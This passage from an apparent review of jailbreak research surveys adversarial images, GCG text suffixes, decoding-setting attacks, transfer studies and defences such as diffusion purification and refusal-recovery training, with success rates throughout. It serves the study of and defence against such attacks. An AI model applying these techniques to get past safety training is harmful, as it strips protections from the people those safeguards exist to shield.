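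The team concluded that the text attack worked but was weaker than the visual ones. This holds for the larger budgets, but the comparison with the 16/255 picture is mixed. The text attack did better than that picture on disinformation (68.9% against 58.9%) and slightly better on RealToxicityPrompts. Its poor overall rate comes mostly from violence and crime, where it cut compliance to 24.0%, less than half the rate with an ordinary picture.

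It is unclear why the text made the model less compliant there, but it may have overridden the request. Zou and colleagues point out that adversarial text can do this, much as "never mind, tell me a joke" would, and the model then answers something else.

Qi and colleagues noted that no theorem guarantees image attacks an advantage over text attacks, and that better methods of searching for adversarial text might narrow the gap.

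### Two attacks from the same summer

Two other teams published related work within weeks. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, began with text attacks in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). They used two existing methods, ARCA and GBDA, to change up to 30 tokens in a conversation to try to make a model use a particular toxic word or phrase. ARCA succeeded in at most 8% of cases on Vicuna, and GBDA in about 1%.

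The attacks' failure on Vicuna could mean that the model was robust or that the methods were poor. To find out which, the team built tests with known solutions. They fed GPT-2, an older and smaller model, huge numbers of short texts until they found one that made it produce a very unlikely word. An attack then had to find that text or another with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1% of these tests and GBDA 3.1%. Given ten times as many tokens, ARCA still solved only 30.6%. As with the defences for image classifiers, the failure of a weak attack was little evidence of robustness.

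Carlini and colleagues then attacked three vision-language models, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter, with images made by running PGD from random noise for at most 500 steps. Every attack succeeded. This rate was higher than Princeton's, but the task was easier. Carlini and colleagues computed a separate image for each toxic target of one to three tokens and counted a success if the target appeared anywhere in the reply, while Qi and colleagues used one image for all 40 requests and required an answer to each. The image attacks still clearly outperformed the text attacks, and Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a stronger text attack would also break aligned models.

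Zou and colleagues supplied one in July. Their attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens after the user's request and tries to find one that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing. GCG closely resembles AutoPrompt, except that at each step it tests replacements at every position in the string instead of picking one position in advance. Both methods got the same number of trials per step. In the first row of the table, the attacker tries to make the model output an exact harmful sentence. In the second, the attacker computes a new string for each request. In the third, one string computed on 25 requests has to work on 100 others.

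| Test | Vicuna 7B, AutoPrompt | Vicuna 7B, GCG | Llama 2 7B Chat, AutoPrompt | Llama 2 7B Chat, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful sentence | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| New string for each request | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| One string, 100 new requests | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

So Qi and colleagues had compared their pictures with a text method that Zou and colleagues improved on a month later. In the bottom row, however, AutoPrompt matched GCG on Vicuna at 98%, while the Princeton text attack on a larger Vicuna had reached between 24.0% and 68.9%, depending on the category. The two experiments used different requests and judges, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the objective held the Princeton text attack back at least as much as the search method did. Zou and colleagues aimed for a reply that starts by agreeing, which is closer to what a jailbreak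 needs than the 66 insults the Princeton attack aimed for.

GCG strings that Zou and colleagues computed on Vicuna and similar open models also worked on models whose weights they did not have. They tried several strings on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. The attack succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. They suspected that GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on its conversations.

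### Whether text attacks have caught up

GCG made text attacks competitive with image attacks, but they still took more computation. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) compares the two on Chameleon-7B, a model that converts images into tokens. Without an attack, the model carried out 2.5% of the harmful requests. The rate rose to 71.3% with an image optimised for each request and 63.8% with GCG text. The image attack took a third of the computation, even though it adjusted 1,024 image tokens and GCG adjusted only 20 text tokens.

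The order changed when the researchers applied circuit breakers, training that disrupts the model's processing when it starts to produce harmful output. Both attacks then mostly failed, with GCG succeeding on 10.0% of requests and the two kinds of picture on 0.0% and 3.8%. An attack that needs less computation against an undefended model may therefore not work better against a defended one.

*FORCE* (2025), which is about making image attacks carry over to other models, includes a comparison on five newer or better-known systems. The GCG strings came from the language model Mistral 7B. Text did better on two of the five:

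| Target model | GCG text | Ordinary PGD picture | FORCE picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 (Mistral) | 74% | 61% | 69% |
| InstructBLIP | 53% | 84% | 92% |
| Idefics3 | 34% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 13% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5% | 5% | 11% |

The text attack had an advantage on LLaVA 1.6, because this version is built around the model on which the researchers computed the strings. The bottom two rows matter more for current systems, since neither method worked well on those models. But these attacks were transferred from other models, and an attacker with the weights of Llama 3.2 Vision or Qwen2.5-VL could probably do much better.

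Text attacks closed much of the gap in success rates, as Qi and colleagues had said they might, and overtook image attacks on some models. Optimising images still takes less computation. *Mask-GCG* (2025) describes the search over tokens as harder than the search over pixels, and lists several methods that other researchers designed to reduce the heavy computation GCG requires. *GPO-V* (2026) gives the ease of optimising pixels as one reason so many attacks on vision-language models use images.

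The same paper identifies a limit of both kinds of attack. Most now try to make the model begin its reply with a fixed opening such as "Sure, here is", which suits models that write from left to right. This objective is only moderately effective against diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a reply at once.

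## Whether image jailbreaks spread between models and can be stopped

Qi and colleagues had the weights of every model they attacked. Outsiders don't have a closed chatbot's weights, so altered images threaten it mainly if images made using an open model also work on it.

Qi and colleagues tested transfer among three open systems. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both use Vicuna as their language model. The researchers built their version of LLaVA on Llama 2 Chat, which is more strongly aligned, and kept the language model's weights fixed to preserve that alignment. On each system, they computed the same four kinds of altered picture as in the main test and measured the share of toxic outputs on the RealToxicityPrompts openings.

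Each attack image increased toxic output from the model it was made on. InstructBLIP's share of toxic outputs rose from 34.2% with a clean image to between 55.7% and 61.3%, and the limit on how much the image could be changed made little difference. The share for LLaVA, which is built on Llama 2, rose from 9.2% to 30.3% at the smallest limit and to between 50.6% and 52.3% at the others. Llama 2's alignment kept the starting rate low and weakened the smallest attack, but larger changes to the image still produced toxic text about half the time.

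The pictures did much less on systems they did not come from. The last column of this table does not appear in the paper.

| Picture computed on | Tested on | Clean picture | Best of four | Worst of four | Average of four (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 57.5% | 50.7% | 55.0% |
| InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 52.4% | 37.2% | 45.1% |
| LLaVA | InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 46.5% | 33.7% | 37.5% |
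| LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 44.8% | 29.7% | 34.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | 9.2% | 17.9% | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| InstructBLIP | LLaVA | 9.2% | 20.6% | 6.6% | 11.5% |

In their main text, Qi and colleagues report only the best of the four pictures for each pair of models, and say so. They conclude that toxicity consistently rises when a picture made on one model is used on another. That holds for the best pictures, but in seven of the 24 tests the transferred picture produced less toxic text than a clean one. On average, LLaVA's pictures had no effect on MiniGPT-4. Reporting the best of four fits an attacker who can try all four on the target and keep the one that works, but it overstates the effect of a single picture spread online on a model it was never tested on.

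Image jailbreaks transferred strongly only between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which share both an image encoder and the Vicuna language model. The test again measured toxic text, not compliance with harmful requests.

### Tests on more than 40 models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, using more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. They searched for an image that made the model give useful answers to harmful requests, an objective closer to a real jailbreak than Princeton's. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and how helpful the answers were.

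They first attacked 30 models one at a time. Each picture jailbroke the model it was made for in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model inside had gone through safety training. None of the pictures worked on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model. They then made each picture against a group of eight models at once, since earlier work on classifiers and on text had found that this helps attacks transfer. Each of these pictures jailbroke all eight models in its group but no others.

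The team looked for cases where transfer should be easy. They took four models that started from identical parts and differed only in how much image-and-text data their developers had added. An image computed on the first model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first model. Further training on the same data also weakened the effect. An image computed on a model after one pass through its training data produced a score of about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack.

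One variant completely resisted jailbreak images made on another version that began from the same parts. The resistant variant's developers first trained only the connector, the small network that turns the image encoder's output into embeddings for the language model, and then trained the language model. The other version trained both together. Schaeffer and colleagues took this as strong evidence that how image information enters the language model is critical to transfer.

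Schaeffer and colleagues did get strong transfer by attacking eight close relatives of the target at once, on every target except the one with the separately trained connector. An attacker will rarely have eight near-copies of a commercial model, though a company that lightly adapts a public model makes this attack easier. The researchers do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and say that limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated attacks.

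### Why text spreads more easily than pictures

The failure to transfer was surprising because text jailbreaks had already transferred from open models to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and altered pictures had transferred between image classifiers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that pictures may offer too much freedom, since there are vastly more possible pictures than short strings of text. The search can therefore find a picture that suits the peculiarities of one model, or of eight, and nothing steers it toward one that suits models in general. The Princeton results fit this loosely, since the tightest limit on changes to the picture gave the best transfer in four of the six pairs.

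Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a more general explanation. They distinguish attacks on the input, which every model receives in the same form, from attacks on a model's internal representation, the numbers it computes from the input. Two models can give the same output for every input and still have quite different internal representations.

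Suppose one network turns a picture into the numbers 3 and 4, multiplies them by 2 and −1, and adds the results to get 2. A second network stores the same numbers and multipliers in the opposite order, so the two networks' outputs match for any picture. Altering the picture therefore changes both outputs by the same amount. But if an attacker adds 1 to the first number stored in each network, the first network's output rises to 4 and the second's falls to 1.

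Gupta and colleagues prove this for networks whose representations differ by a random rotation. If a representation has H numbers, the effect that carries over averages about √(2/(πH)) of the original in size. For H = 4,096, common in smaller language models, that is 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to push the second network the wrong way as the right way.

They then tested the idea on real models, starting with ten image classifiers of the same design that they trained from different random starts. Changes to the picture also fooled classifiers they had not attacked, but changes to the numbers computed inside a classifier mostly fooled only that classifier. On language models, they optimised 80 embeddings that do not correspond to words. These jailbroke the model they were optimised on but almost never another one. On the family of vision-language models that Schaeffer and colleagues had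 used, they optimised GCG text on two models at a time and tried it on 14 others. Its success rate there ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the models contained the same language model.

On this account, a jailbreak image behaves like an attack on the representation. The language model receives only the embeddings, and each system arranges these differently. Gupta and colleagues did get jailbreak images to transfer between models whose embeddings were similar enough after the connector.

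The explanation is not clear-cut, because a picture is also an input that every system receives in the same form. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their view fits best where developers have attached an encoder to a finished language model. Yet the 2024 experiments also failed to produce transferable pictures on Chameleon, which instead converts pictures into its own tokens. Whether a picture transfers may depend on its content, since models interpret an ordinary photograph in much the same way but differ on a pattern of noise.

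### Results on commercial models

Two later papers report transferring image jailbreaks between models, which Schaeffer and colleagues failed to do. *Defense-to-Attack* (2025) tests pictures computed on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP against Google's Gemini. The table shows the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded, as a range across the three models that supplied the pictures.

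| Set of requests | Baseline without the new method | With the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-Instruction | 5.0% | 45–50% |
| AdvBench | 2.0% | 36–41% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 1.2% | 50–57% |
| RedTeam-2K | 3.3% | 51–58% |

These rates are high for a commercial model, but they measure the whole attack, not the effect of the picture alone. BAP, an older attack that changes both the wording of the request and the picture, reached 50% to 53% on the last set, so the new method added at most five points. The rates also barely depend on which model supplied the picture. They would probably vary more if the attack relied mainly on a noise pattern tied to one model, so the wording seems to contribute a good deal.

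Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, claim to have made the first single picture that works on many harmful requests and many models, though they computed it on only one model. They tested it on six open models and on GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, and say it clearly beats earlier gradient-based attacks, including Princeton's. In line with the freedom argument, they restricted the search so that the picture could not depend on fine details that matter to only one model, and pushed it towards recognisable shapes. They also rewarded answers with the right meaning instead of one exact wording.

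If their result holds up, the failures of 2024 had more to do with how researchers searched than with any natural resistance in the models. But the three commercial targets are all small, cheap models, and Claude 3 Haiku dates from 2024, so success against them is weak evidence about the companies' strongest systems.

Some of the disagreement is about how to count successful attacks. In early 2024 Niu and colleagues reported jailbreak images that transferred between open models, and Schaeffer and colleagues tried to work out why. Niu's team counted any reply that did not open with a stock refusal as a success, even if it was nonsense, and gave no figures for how often the models complied without an attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA one of Niu's showcase examples, a request for a fake news story, without an image, it wrote almost the same story. They also found that success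 rates on ordinary inputs varied by ten points from chance alone, more than many of the differences Niu's team reported.

A useful test of whether an image jailbreak transfers between models compares the jailbreak image with an ordinary one on the same requests, keeps the wording fixed, and checks that the replies help with the harmful task. The 2023 Princeton test met the first two conditions but not the third.

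### Adding noise and restoring the picture

Adversarial training and certified defences are poorly suited to chatbots because they usually assume small changes to the input and a fixed set of output classes. Qi and colleagues argue that they also require too much compute for models this large.

A defence that cleans the picture before the model receives it avoids these problems. Qi and colleagues tried one called DiffPure. It mixes random noise into the picture and then has a diffusion model, a program that learned to turn noise into realistic pictures, restore it. The noise should drown the attacker's pattern, and the restored picture should look like an ordinary one. The mixing step is:

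x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · η

Here x_0 is the picture, η is random noise and α_t sets the balance between them. Qi and colleagues tried noise weights √(1 − α_t) of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which lower the original picture's weight, √α_t, from 0.97 at the first setting to 0.66 at the last. They restored the pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public image generator, and repeated the toxicity test on MiniGPT-4, whose rate with a clean picture was 34.8%.

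| Altered picture | No defence | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| No limit | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

The weakest noise gave the best single result, cutting the toxic share from 67.2% to 29.9%, below the rate for a clean picture. Only the middle level brought every picture back to roughly the clean rate. Three of the twelve treated cases stayed close to 50%, two of them for the picture with the smallest changes, which noise should disrupt most easily. The results are therefore more mixed than Qi and colleagues' conclusion that all three levels worked.

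The defence reduced some of the attack's effects even where the total stayed high. For the 16/255 picture at the weakest noise, identity attacks fell from 8.4% of outputs to 4.0%, compared with 2.7% for a clean picture, but profanity did not fall. It is hard to say how much of the remaining toxicity comes from the attack, because the published results do not include the clean panda after the same treatment. The defence changes the picture, and MiniGPT-4's toxicity varies with the picture even without a working attack. For example, three of the four attack pictures made on LLaVA lowered MiniGPT-4's rate to about 30%.

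Qi and colleagues also did not try an adaptive attack, which would look for a picture that still works after the defence adds noise and restores it. They call the defence's robustness to such attacks unknown in the version they published at the AAAI conference in 2024. They did not measure how well the model could still describe a restored picture or read small print in it, which a company would want to know before using the method on every upload.

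### Defences in commercial and open systems

OpenAI's own tests were the first sign that the problem reached commercial systems. OpenAI cited the Princeton work in its system card, or safety report, for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures. According to Qi and colleagues, OpenAI had confirmed similar threats in private testing and added protections in response. That does not show that the Princeton pictures themselves worked on GPT-4V. In a 2024 test that included GPT-4V, Shuo Chen and colleagues found that attacks like Princeton's transferred poorly.

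Developers of open models had done less. Schaeffer and colleagues list 11 families of open vision-language models, from BLIP to Qwen-VL-Chat, and none had safety training after its developers added the image part. Some started from a language model that had learned to refuse, but the further training used to build the combined system can undo this, because even harmless training weakens refusals. LLaVA's usual design carries that risk, so the Princeton team kept Llama 2's weights fixed.

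Other defences work inside the model or on its replies. Circuit breakers, which stopped nearly all the image attacks on Chameleon, don't need to detect anything odd in the picture, so they can also stop text attacks. Output filters share this advantage but differ in what they flag as harmful. In Qi and colleagues' test with 1,000 harmful prompts, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 9.4% of the replies given with a clean picture and a classifier called ToxiGen flagged 7.8%, while a preference model from the OpenAssistant project gave a low score to 36.3%. A company that relies on one such tool will miss whatever harmful replies the tool misses, and a stricter setting blocks more harmless ones.

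Schaeffer and colleagues could jailbreak every model whose weights they had, so they recommend adding a detector that checks whether an image is jailbreaking the model at that moment. In *Defense-to-Attack*, Gemini's combined protections stopped at least 95% of the baseline attempts and about half of the prepared ones, which gives a rough idea of how well a commercial system's protections work.

### Models that attackers run themselves

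All of these filters need somebody to run them. A company that hosts a model can clean, check or block every picture and reply, because they pass through its computers. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model on their own machine and can leave out DiffPure, a moderation service or a detector, since each is a separate program. A licence can require them to keep the filter, but nothing in the model enforces that.

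Qi and colleagues therefore count attacks on downloaded models as a hazard of releasing powerful models openly. These attacks don't need to transfer between different models, because every copy of an open model has the same weights and one posted picture works on all of them. Companies that build a hosted service on an open model are also at risk, since an attacker can study the public version first. Such a company can at least run filters, and a picture made on the original should work less well the more the company trains its own copy.

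For a downloaded model, though, the altered picture may add little to what an attacker can already do. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune the refusals away, which takes some skill and, for a large model, expensive hardware. They can also try to get around the refusals without either, by changing the settings that control how the model picks the next word.

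## Jailbreaking open models by changing how they generate text, October 2023

Four months after the image attack, a second Princeton team got past refusals by changing how models generated their replies, without changing the models' weights or the wording of requests. In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2024) report that the attack success rate rose from 0% to more than 95% across 11 open models. The paper first appeared in October 2023 and was a spotlight at ICLR, a machine learning conference, the following year.

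In its generation exploitation attack, the team varied the decoding settings and also tried leaving out the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. The user's request stayed the same in both cases. The paper's abstract describes the attack as changing only the decoding method, which is slightly too narrow because removing the system prompt changes the text the model receives.

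### Why one test setting can mislead

Developers of open models usually tested their safety training with a single default setting for generating text. Meta, for example, used one fixed method when it reported violation rates below 5% for its Llama 2 Chat models. The default in the Princeton comparison was a temperature of 0.1 and a top-p of 0.9, which makes a model's replies almost the same every time.

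In the earlier invented example, "Sorry" had a 70% chance of opening the reply. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 cuts the chance that the reply opens with "Sure" or "Here" from 15% to about one in 280 million, and the top-p cut-off then removes even that. A tester using these settings could send the request thousands of times, get only apologies, and never see the other replies the model gives at temperature 1.

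People also change these settings for innocent reasons. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that higher temperatures help with creative writing, and that newer cut-off rules keep the text readable at temperatures that used to produce gibberish. A company that raises the temperature for a story-writing product could therefore weaken the model's refusals by accident.

### The design of the experiment

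The 11 models came from four families. In their names, the number before the B is the number of weights in billions.

| Family | Versions tested | Safety training before release |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 7B, 13B, 33B | None stated, though it picked up refusals from ChatGPT conversations |
| MPT | 7B, 30B | None stated |
| Falcon | 7B, 40B | None stated |
| Llama 2 | 7B, 13B | None |
| Llama 2 Chat | 7B, 13B | Yes, by Meta |

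The harmful requests came from two collections. AdvBench has 520 requests, which Zou and colleagues had published with their text attack. The Princeton team wrote MaliciousInstruct, which has 100 requests covering ten kinds of malicious intent.

The team tried 49 decoding strategies: 20 temperatures, 20 values of top-p and nine of top-k. They changed one setting at a time because testing every combination would have meant 3,600 strategies. Not all of the 49 made the model more random, since a top-k of 1 always picks the most probable token. Running each strategy with and without the system prompt gave 98 configurations.

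A program then scored the replies for safety, and the team judged each request by its most unsafe reply, so the attack succeeded on a request if any configuration produced a misaligned reply. For the two Llama 2 Chat models, the team drew eight replies to each request with each of the 49 decoding strategies, or 392 replies per request.

This is a worst-case measure, like the ones researchers had adopted for image classifiers. It fits the case of an attacker who runs the model on their own computer and can keep trying, but it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would get a harmful reply.

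### What the 95% counts

The attack's success rate was above 95% on all 11 models. Huang and colleagues report that it also beat the strongest text attack of the time, by Zou and colleagues, with about a thirtieth of the computation. It needs less computation because it only has to generate replies and score them.

But the headline figure is misleading for nine of the eleven models, because only the two Llama 2 Chat models had explicit safety training, and an attack can't break refusals that a model never learned. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that the plain Llama 2 7B model, without any attack, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the 330 harmful requests in a test set called HEx-PHI. Vicuna is an intermediate case, since its refusals were already unreliable in the image study.

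The rise from 0% to 95% therefore describes the two chat models, and those are the result that matters.

A misaligned reply also isn't necessarily useful. People who checked the misaligned replies found that more than half gave harmful instructions. If the same share holds for Llama 2 Chat 7B, at least 47% of requests produced harmful instructions, compared with the 95% that the scorer counted as misaligned. This is still a serious failure for a model that refused all of these requests under its default settings.

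*Rainbow Teaming (2024)*, which generates attack prompts automatically, compared automated scorers with human judges. Four people, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama Guard judged the same 100 exchanges with Llama 2 Chat models. The people rated 70% of the replies harmful on average, GPT-4 rated 66% and Llama Guard 77%. GPT-4 agreed with the people on 81% of replies, about as often as the people agreed with each other (83%). Taking the worst of several hundred replies makes scoring errors more damaging, because it tends to select replies the program wrongly marks as harmful.

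Some later versions of the test used a cruder rule for judging success. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), on which Yangsibo Huang was one of three lead authors, drew five replies to each request and counted a success if any of them lacked the usual phrases of refusal, so gibberish would count. The paper also dropped the system prompt and the markers that show the model where the user's message begins and ends. Llama 2 Chat was trained with those markers, so leaving them out changes more than the decoding.

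Whether the attack is "catastrophic", as the title says, depends partly on what an attacker gains. Wei and colleagues point out that anyone can download the plain Llama 2 models, which have no guardrails, so breaking the chat versions adds no new risk. The chat versions probably follow instructions better, which would make them somewhat more useful to an attacker. The finding matters more as a warning that a developer could measure almost no harmful replies in testing and release a model that gave them readily under other settings.

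### Later tests of the same attack

Qi and colleagues ran the attack again on Llama 2 Chat 7B, with the same 49 strategies and no system prompt. They drew one reply per strategy, used GPT-4 as the judge, and counted a success only if the most harmful reply got the highest score on a five-point harmfulness scale. Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych (2025), a German-led team, also tested the attack as a baseline for their own in *Turning Logic Against Itself*. They counted a reply as harmful only if both GPT-4 and one of the authors judged it so.

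| Test on Llama 2 Chat 7B | What counted as a success | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Worst reply misaligned, according to a scoring program | 95% |
| Qi and colleagues, MaliciousInstruct | Worst reply given GPT-4's top harmfulness score | 84.3% |
| Qi and colleagues, HEx-PHI | Worst reply given GPT-4's top harmfulness score | 54.9% |
| Sachdeva and colleagues, three sets of 50 requests | Harmful according to both GPT-4 and a person | 0–2% |

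The first re-test largely confirms the original result. With an eighth as many replies and a strict judge, the attack still worked on 84 of the 100 MaliciousInstruct requests. Its success rate fell from 84.3% on that set to 54.9% on HEx-PHI, where the same model gave harmful answers to at most 1.5% of requests without an attack. The success rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of requests, and a rate above 95% on one set may not carry over to another.

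The second re-test is hard to reconcile with the others. Sachdeva and colleagues tried the attack on Llama 2 Chat, three newer open models and GPT-4o. It succeeded on 13 of the 750 combinations of model and request, compared with 10 of 750 when they simply asked. Neither strict scoring nor the system prompt can fully explain the low success rate, because Qi and colleagues also scored strictly and both teams left the system prompt out of the open models. Differences in the requests might account for part of the gap, but hardly for a fall from 54.9% to 2% or less. (One of the sets, MaliciousInstructions, is unrelated to the Princeton set despite having almost the same name.) The most likely cause is the number of replies, since a test that samples only a few per request will produce a success rate close to that of plain requests. If so, the low result does not show that newer models resist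 an attacker who samples many replies.

Without a safety system prompt, Llama 2 Chat still answered only 2 of the 150 harmful requests when asked directly. Its refusals therefore did not depend on the system prompt, at least for one reply to a direct question. Most of the rise to 84.3% in the first re-test must have come from varying the decoding and drawing many replies.

Meta first released Llama 2 Chat with a system prompt focused on safety, then withdrew the prompt because it led the model to refuse too many harmless requests, according to *Rainbow Teaming*. Most people soon ran the model without the prompt, so an attacker who leaves it out is doing nothing unusual.

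The first re-test also allows a comparison with GCG, the text attack by Zou and colleagues. On HEx-PHI, GCG reached 36.5% against Llama 2 Chat 7B, compared with 54.9% for the decoding attack. The comparison is not quite fair to GCG, which was run against the official system prompt, although Qi and colleagues also favored GCG by reporting the average of its three best runs out of ten.

Attackers have fewer options with closed models, because the company decides which settings customers can change. Sachdeva and colleagues got harmful replies from GPT-4o to 4 of 150 requests with the decoding attack and 3 of 150 without it. When Xie and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini for SORRY-Bench, the interface did not let them set the temperature, so they had to use the default of 1.0.

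### Why the settings matter so much

Qi and colleagues measured how much refusals depend on the opening words of a reply. Llama 2 Chat 7B began 96.1% of its replies to HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the base Llama 2 7B model, which has no safety training, begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model continued with harmful content in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%. Raising the temperature can have a similar effect, because random sampling sometimes produces an opening that isn't a refusal.

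Ordinary training does little to fix this, for two reasons. People who write example answers don't write a harmful opening and then a refusal, so the model never learns to stop halfway. In training from human feedback, raters score replies the model generated. Once the model has learned to open with an apology, nearly all of those replies are refusals, and the harmful ones are too rare to be penalised.

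Wei and colleagues found a related weakness in the weights of Llama 2 Chat. Only about 3% of the weights mattered for refusing but not for general ability. Deleting fewer than 1% of the weights was enough for the decoding attack to succeed, and the model still did reasonably well on ordinary tests of reasoning and knowledge.

### Training against the attack

Huang and colleagues proposed a remedy called generation-aware alignment, which trains the model on replies generated under many different settings. If the explanation above is right, this should help because varied settings bring out harmful replies that the default settings would almost never produce, and training can then make those replies less likely.

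The defence cut the attack's success rate on Llama 2 Chat 7B from 95% to 69%. The team describes it as reasonable, but a developer who used it would still have to assume that a determined user could get past the model's refusals.

Qi and colleagues got a much larger reduction by training the model to recover after starting a harmful answer. They paired each of 256 harmful requests with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the model saw the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and had to continue with the refusal. In the other half, it had to refuse from the beginning. They also trained it on ordinary requests paired with its own earlier answers, so that it would stay helpful.

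| Attack on Llama 2 Chat 7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding attack, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Decoding attack, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG text attack, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |

Performance in ordinary use fell only slightly. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, a judge preferred the model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

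The results suggest that training a model to correct course after a bad opening works better than making bad openings rarer, though the studies used different scorers and their rates are not directly comparable. The tests of this training supplied at most 40 tokens of a harmful answer, well within the 100 that the training covered, and none of the attacks was designed to defeat it. GCG still succeeded on almost a fifth of requests, and fine-tuning on harmful examples could still remove the refusals.

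### Newer models

Refusals still weaken at high temperatures in models from 2026, but much less than the 2023 headline result suggests. Howard and colleagues tested seven open models, including versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. They first recorded which requests each model refused when it always picked the most probable token. Then they raised the temperature to 2.0, twice the highest value in the Princeton experiment. On average, 91.9% of the refusals persisted, ranging from 84.0% to 97.9% across models. For between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused requests, at least one of ten replies was coherent and not a refusal.

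These figures don't measure harm directly. A model should answer about half of the 2,650 test requests, including harmless questions that only sound dangerous, so some of the refusals lost at the higher temperature were mistakes.

Howard and colleagues also propose a fix that doesn't change the model's weights. Before sampling a reply, their program generates the opening of the most probable one and compares it with a list of the model's usual refusal phrases. If it matches, the program finishes the refusal and returns it; otherwise it discards the opening and samples as usual. This preserved 98.3% of refusals and added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time for requests that the model didn't refuse. The fix would suit a company that lets customers choose the temperature, but it wouldn't protect a downloaded model, because an attacker could leave it out.

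Temperature seems to matter more than top-k or top-p, at least for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *SafeChain (2025)* reports that one safety score for a small version of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2, while changes to top-k and top-p made no significant difference. In the Princeton experiment, 29 of the 49 strategies varied top-k or top-p. These strategies may have helped mainly by giving the model more chances to produce a bad reply.

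Raising the temperature does not always produce more harmful replies on average. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models at four temperatures, five times each. A judge classed each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received replies in more than one class across the 20 attempts. Yet the rate of full compliance was lowest at the highest temperature, 1.0, where it was 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some replies at that temperature were too incoherent to count as answers.

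The unstable requests were mostly borderline. Of the 112 requests about copyright, 89.3% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent judging caused some of the variation. Even with the temperature at 0, between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests got different verdicts from one run to the next.

SORRY-Bench supports this. Xie and colleagues drew one reply per request from most models at a temperature of 0.7, and the results closely matched when they retested six models at a temperature of 0. A benchmark of typical behaviour can therefore use almost any sensible temperature and get similar results. The Princeton attack got different results because it kept the worst of 49 or more replies to each request.

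## What repeated attempts do to a safety score

Keeping the worst of many replies changes what a success rate measures. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to each of 100 requests 2% of the time. A test that takes one reply per request will find about two harmful answers and 98 refusals. An attacker who can ask again cares about something else, the chance that at least one reply in K attempts is harmful. If p is the chance for each reply, K refusals in a row have a probability of (1 − p)^K, so the attacker succeeds with a probability of

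1 − (1 − p)^K

At p = 0.02, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^49, or about 63%, in 49 attempts and about 86% in 98. The 2023 Princeton experiment used 49 configurations without the change of system prompt and 98 with it. The team drew 392 replies per request from Llama 2 Chat, and with that many attempts the chance is above 99.9%.

The same formula shows that a single refusal is weak evidence of safety. To rule out a 2% chance of harm on one request with 95% confidence, a tester needs 149 refusals in a row, because 0.98^149 is just under 5%. Most tests use far fewer. According to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), research on attacks mostly uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so repeating a test adds almost no information.

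### Unequal chances and identical attempts

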